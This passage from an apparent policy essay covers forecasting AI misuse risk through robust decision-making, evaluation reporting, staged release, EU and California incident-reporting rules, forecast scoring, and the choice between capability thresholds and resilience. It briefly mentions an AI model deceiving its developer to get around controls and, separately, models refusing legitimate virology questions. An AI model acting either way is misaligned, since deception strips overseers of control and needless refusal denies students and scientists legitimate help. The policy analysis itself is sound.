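The other method, robust decision-making, starts from a proposed decision and searches for the conditions in which it would fail. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe running a computer model hundreds or thousands of times to see how plans perform across a range of plausible futures. They designed the method for deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree how likely each future is. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) argues that relying on predictions in a fast-changing world can be "counter-productive and sometimes dangerous".

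Four futures are enough to show how it works. The forecast of 1.2 assumed 200 attempts and a completion rate of 0.12, and the forecast of 6.0 assumed 400 attempts and a rate of 0.30. Combining these values in every way gives:

| | AI helps in few attempts (0.12) | AI helps as much as in the test (0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 attempts | 1.2 events: safeguard wastes 6 | 3.0 events: safeguard saves 3 |
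| 400 attempts | 2.4 events: safeguard breaks even | 6.0 events: safeguard saves 18 |

The safeguard loses money in only one of the four cases. With the other terms fixed, it saves more than it costs whenever criminals complete more than 24 intrusions a year. The firms no longer have to agree on a forecast, only on whether criminals are likely to exceed that number.

They can also decide in advance what would make them reverse a decision. Suppose they pay for the service by the quarter and detect 60 per cent of completed intrusions, as in the original example. They should expect 1.8 detections a quarter in the mildest future and 9 in the worst. They could buy the service now and cancel it if they detect fewer than five intrusions in the first quarter. If intrusions are independent, they would wrongly cancel about 5 per cent of the time in the worst future and wrongly keep the service about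 4 per cent of the time in the mildest. Cancelling after one quarter would limit the waste to 1.5 units.

But a signpost can fail if criminals learn to hide their intrusions. If they made only 200 attempts but hid 80 per cent of their intrusions, there would also be 6.0 severe events a year. The firms would detect 1.5 intrusions a quarter, fewer than in the mildest future, and cancel a service they badly needed. They could guard against this by hiring testers to break in and see how often anyone notices. Running the model more times wouldn't reveal the problem unless someone had thought to let the detection rate vary.

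### Reporting the weak links beside the score

Decision-makers can't do any of this with only a test score. They also need to know which links in the effect chain the test covered and how uncertain the others are.

Published scores often lack even the details of the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online system that displays four signals beside AI test results: whether an outsider could rerun the test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. A summary for officials explains gaps in plain language, for example by warning that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

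They applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 per cent of cases, the report left out at least one detail needed to rerun the test. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of 181 cases, although some of these differences could be due to chance.

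These signals help a reader judge whether a score is sound, but they don't cover the later links in the effect chain. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses some of those links. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, suggests that companies document how a test environment differs from the real world. They also have to estimate how likely and how severe each major risk is. They can give a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros, or just a single word such as "moderate".

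Companies that follow the chapter must also add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for testers failing to draw out a model's full ability, for later improvements, and for people getting around the safeguards. GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score jumped with better software, which shows that the margin may have to be large. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own safety frameworks often leave out such margins.

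The companies must also tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their case for release would no longer hold. These resemble the expiry conditions that Richard and colleagues propose for military agents. For the intrusion example, a useful report would give the range of 1.2 to 6.0 events and explain that the completion rate came from a copied network and the number of attempts from past records. It would also state that the case for release no longer holds if attempts more than double.

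### Releasing in stages

A developer can reduce some of this uncertainty by starting with few users. The European Commission's chapter lists staged access among its examples of safeguards. A company might first let only vetted customers use a model through its own servers, then admit more people if monitoring shows no serious problems. It might also delay publishing the model's weights, which matters most because it can close an account but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

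An uneventful first stage is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose a company gives 1,000 people access and none of them misuses the model. Even if the company detects all misuse and these people are typical of later users, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 people in a million. If the company vets the first users, they won't be typical, because vetting is meant to keep criminals out. The first stage can reveal unexpected faults and how ordinary users behave, but it can't show how many criminals will try the model later.

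A staged release can still reduce harm if the first users are defenders who use the time to find and fix their own weaknesses. But everyone else has to wait for the benefits, and an overcautious company may delay the wider release while it waits for evidence that a small release can never provide.

A staged public release also doesn't cover internal use, where the Hugging Face intrusion began. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how companies make decisions about this use.

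### What companies have to monitor and report

After releasing a model, companies could observe much that tests cannot measure. Ziosi and colleagues sort this information into three kinds: where organisations deploy the model, how people use the products built on it, and what harm results. They find that companies disclose little about deployment or use. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymised usage statistics, while public databases of incidents rely on voluntary reports. If someone downloads a model and runs it privately, its developer receives none of this information.

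Companies that follow the European Code must monitor their models for as long as those models are on the market. They can do this by collecting users' complaints, studying records of use in ways that protect privacy, or searching known malware and public forums for signs of misuse. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is comparable to one already judged safe.

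The AI Act itself requires developers of these models to report serious incidents. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for doing so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). California has a separate law, SB 53, for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, sets different deadlines:

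| Rules | What happened | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| European Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| European Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| European Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| European Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |
| California | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days |
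| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The European deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the Californian ones from when it discovers the incident or the danger. Under the Code, a report must include the chain of events that led to the harm, and later reports must also analyse the root cause and any related pattern of near misses. These reports could help forecasters greatly by showing which link failed. However, the law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting an incident unclear.

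California's definition is much narrower. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. For cyber attacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

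The Hugging Face intrusion would probably count as a serious breach under the European Code. It might not count in California, since it caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The severe losses in the intrusion example would not count there either, unless a single incident caused enormous losses.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* interprets the law as a way to build evidence for later regulation. The law should reveal some disasters and alarming near misses, but it will be a poor source of data on how often misuse succeeds, because developers don't have to report how often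 attempts fail.

### Keeping score

Evaluators can learn from these records only if they wrote down beforehand what they expected. Ziosi and colleagues note that an established risk standard already recommends comparing predicted and actual outcomes. The European chapter includes part of this idea. It requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of risk, and to set a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. But a company could predict these levels well and still be bad at predicting harm, because the levels are mainly based on capability.

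A simple way to score a yes-or-no forecast is to square the difference between its probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that firms will detect more than 18 intrusions next year, and another gives 50 per cent. If firms do detect more than 18, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.25, and the lower score is better. Averaging each forecaster's scores over many forecasts shows who forecasts well.

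Ranges are also easy to check. If an evaluator gives ten independent 90 per cent ranges and only five contain the result, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because ten well-calibrated ranges would miss five or more results less than once in 500 times.

Because people may act on a forecast, an evaluator should record a separate forecast for each choice the firms might make, such as 6.0 severe events without the safeguard and 3.0 with it. The evaluator will be able to check only the forecast for the choice the firms actually make.

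Scoring forecasts works badly for rare disasters. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, ten years without one are almost equally likely under both views (90 per cent under the first and 99 per cent under the second). Forecasters can instead be scored on earlier links in the causal chain, such as how quickly firms patch a known flaw or how long open models take to match a closed one. Barnett and Thiergart are pessimistic even about forecasts of capability. They point out that evaluators have no track record yet, and that there may be too few generations of models to establish one before models become dangerous.

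### Thresholds or resilience?

Some people want to restrict models that cross a capability threshold before anyone has observed harm. One of their main reasons is that if a model helped someone release a new pathogen, monitoring would record the result too late. Barnett and Thiergart follow the same reasoning when they propose halting development if safety assumptions are poorly justified. The European chapter also appeals to the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, and bars a company from proceeding with a model until the company judges the risks acceptable.

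Others would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harmful uses of AI. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk are too unreliable to justify drastic restrictions, and that resilience should be the main aim of policy. Bernardi and colleagues instead want adaptation to complement restrictions.

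Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. To protect infrastructure from cyber attacks, for example, governments could help avoid attacks by making them harder or riskier to attempt, such as through agreements to prosecute attackers across borders. Operators could use AI to defend their systems, and prepare spare capacity and rapid repair plans to remedy the damage if an attack succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim to have shown that the measures work.

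They argue against relying only on restrictions because restrictions become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. Restrictions also block good uses. A model that refuses questions about viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists trying to fight disease.

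To justify a restriction, its supporters need evidence that the harm would be severe, that the threshold marks a real increase in danger, and that the harm would come too fast or be too permanent for people to respond afterwards. They must show that the restriction would keep the capability from people who would misuse it, which is difficult if a similar model is already free to download. They also need to estimate what everyone else would lose from it.

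Advocates of resilience also depend on forecasts, because nobody can choose which defences to build without some idea of what the attacks will be. They need to show that the defences would be ready in time and work against more capable models, and that society could bear the harm the defences fail to prevent. Adaptation can work. In Britain, one of Bernardi and colleagues' examples, speed limits and safety campaigns helped to reduce pedestrian deaths. But officials could learn from many separate road accidents, and a society might not get a second chance after a pandemic.

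Minimising the largest regret doesn't settle the dispute either. Suppose a disaster would cost 10,000 units, its yearly chance is between 0.01 and 1 per cent, and a restriction costs 20 units a year and halves that chance. The restriction's net effect could be anywhere from a loss of 19.5 units a year to a saving of 30, so a decision-maker who minimises the largest regret would adopt it. If the upper limit were 0.5 per cent, the restriction could save at most 5 units a year, and they would refuse it. The decision therefore depends on the upper limit, and no record of past disasters could show which limit is right.

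The case for resilience seems stronger for frequent, repairable harms such as most ransomware, because firms can count attacks and learn from them to improve their defences. Thresholds are easier to justify where a single event could kill many people, provided that the restriction would actually prevent people from obtaining the capability.

The two approaches can also work together. Suppose firms need a year to fix the weaknesses that a new model can exploit, and a restriction keeps similar models from criminals for seven months. Firms that start work immediately are then exposed for five months, while those that wait for the first attacks are still exposed for twelve, only later. In this example, a restriction reduces harm only if firms use the delay to prepare, so a government that imposes one should also make sure that defenders know what to fix.
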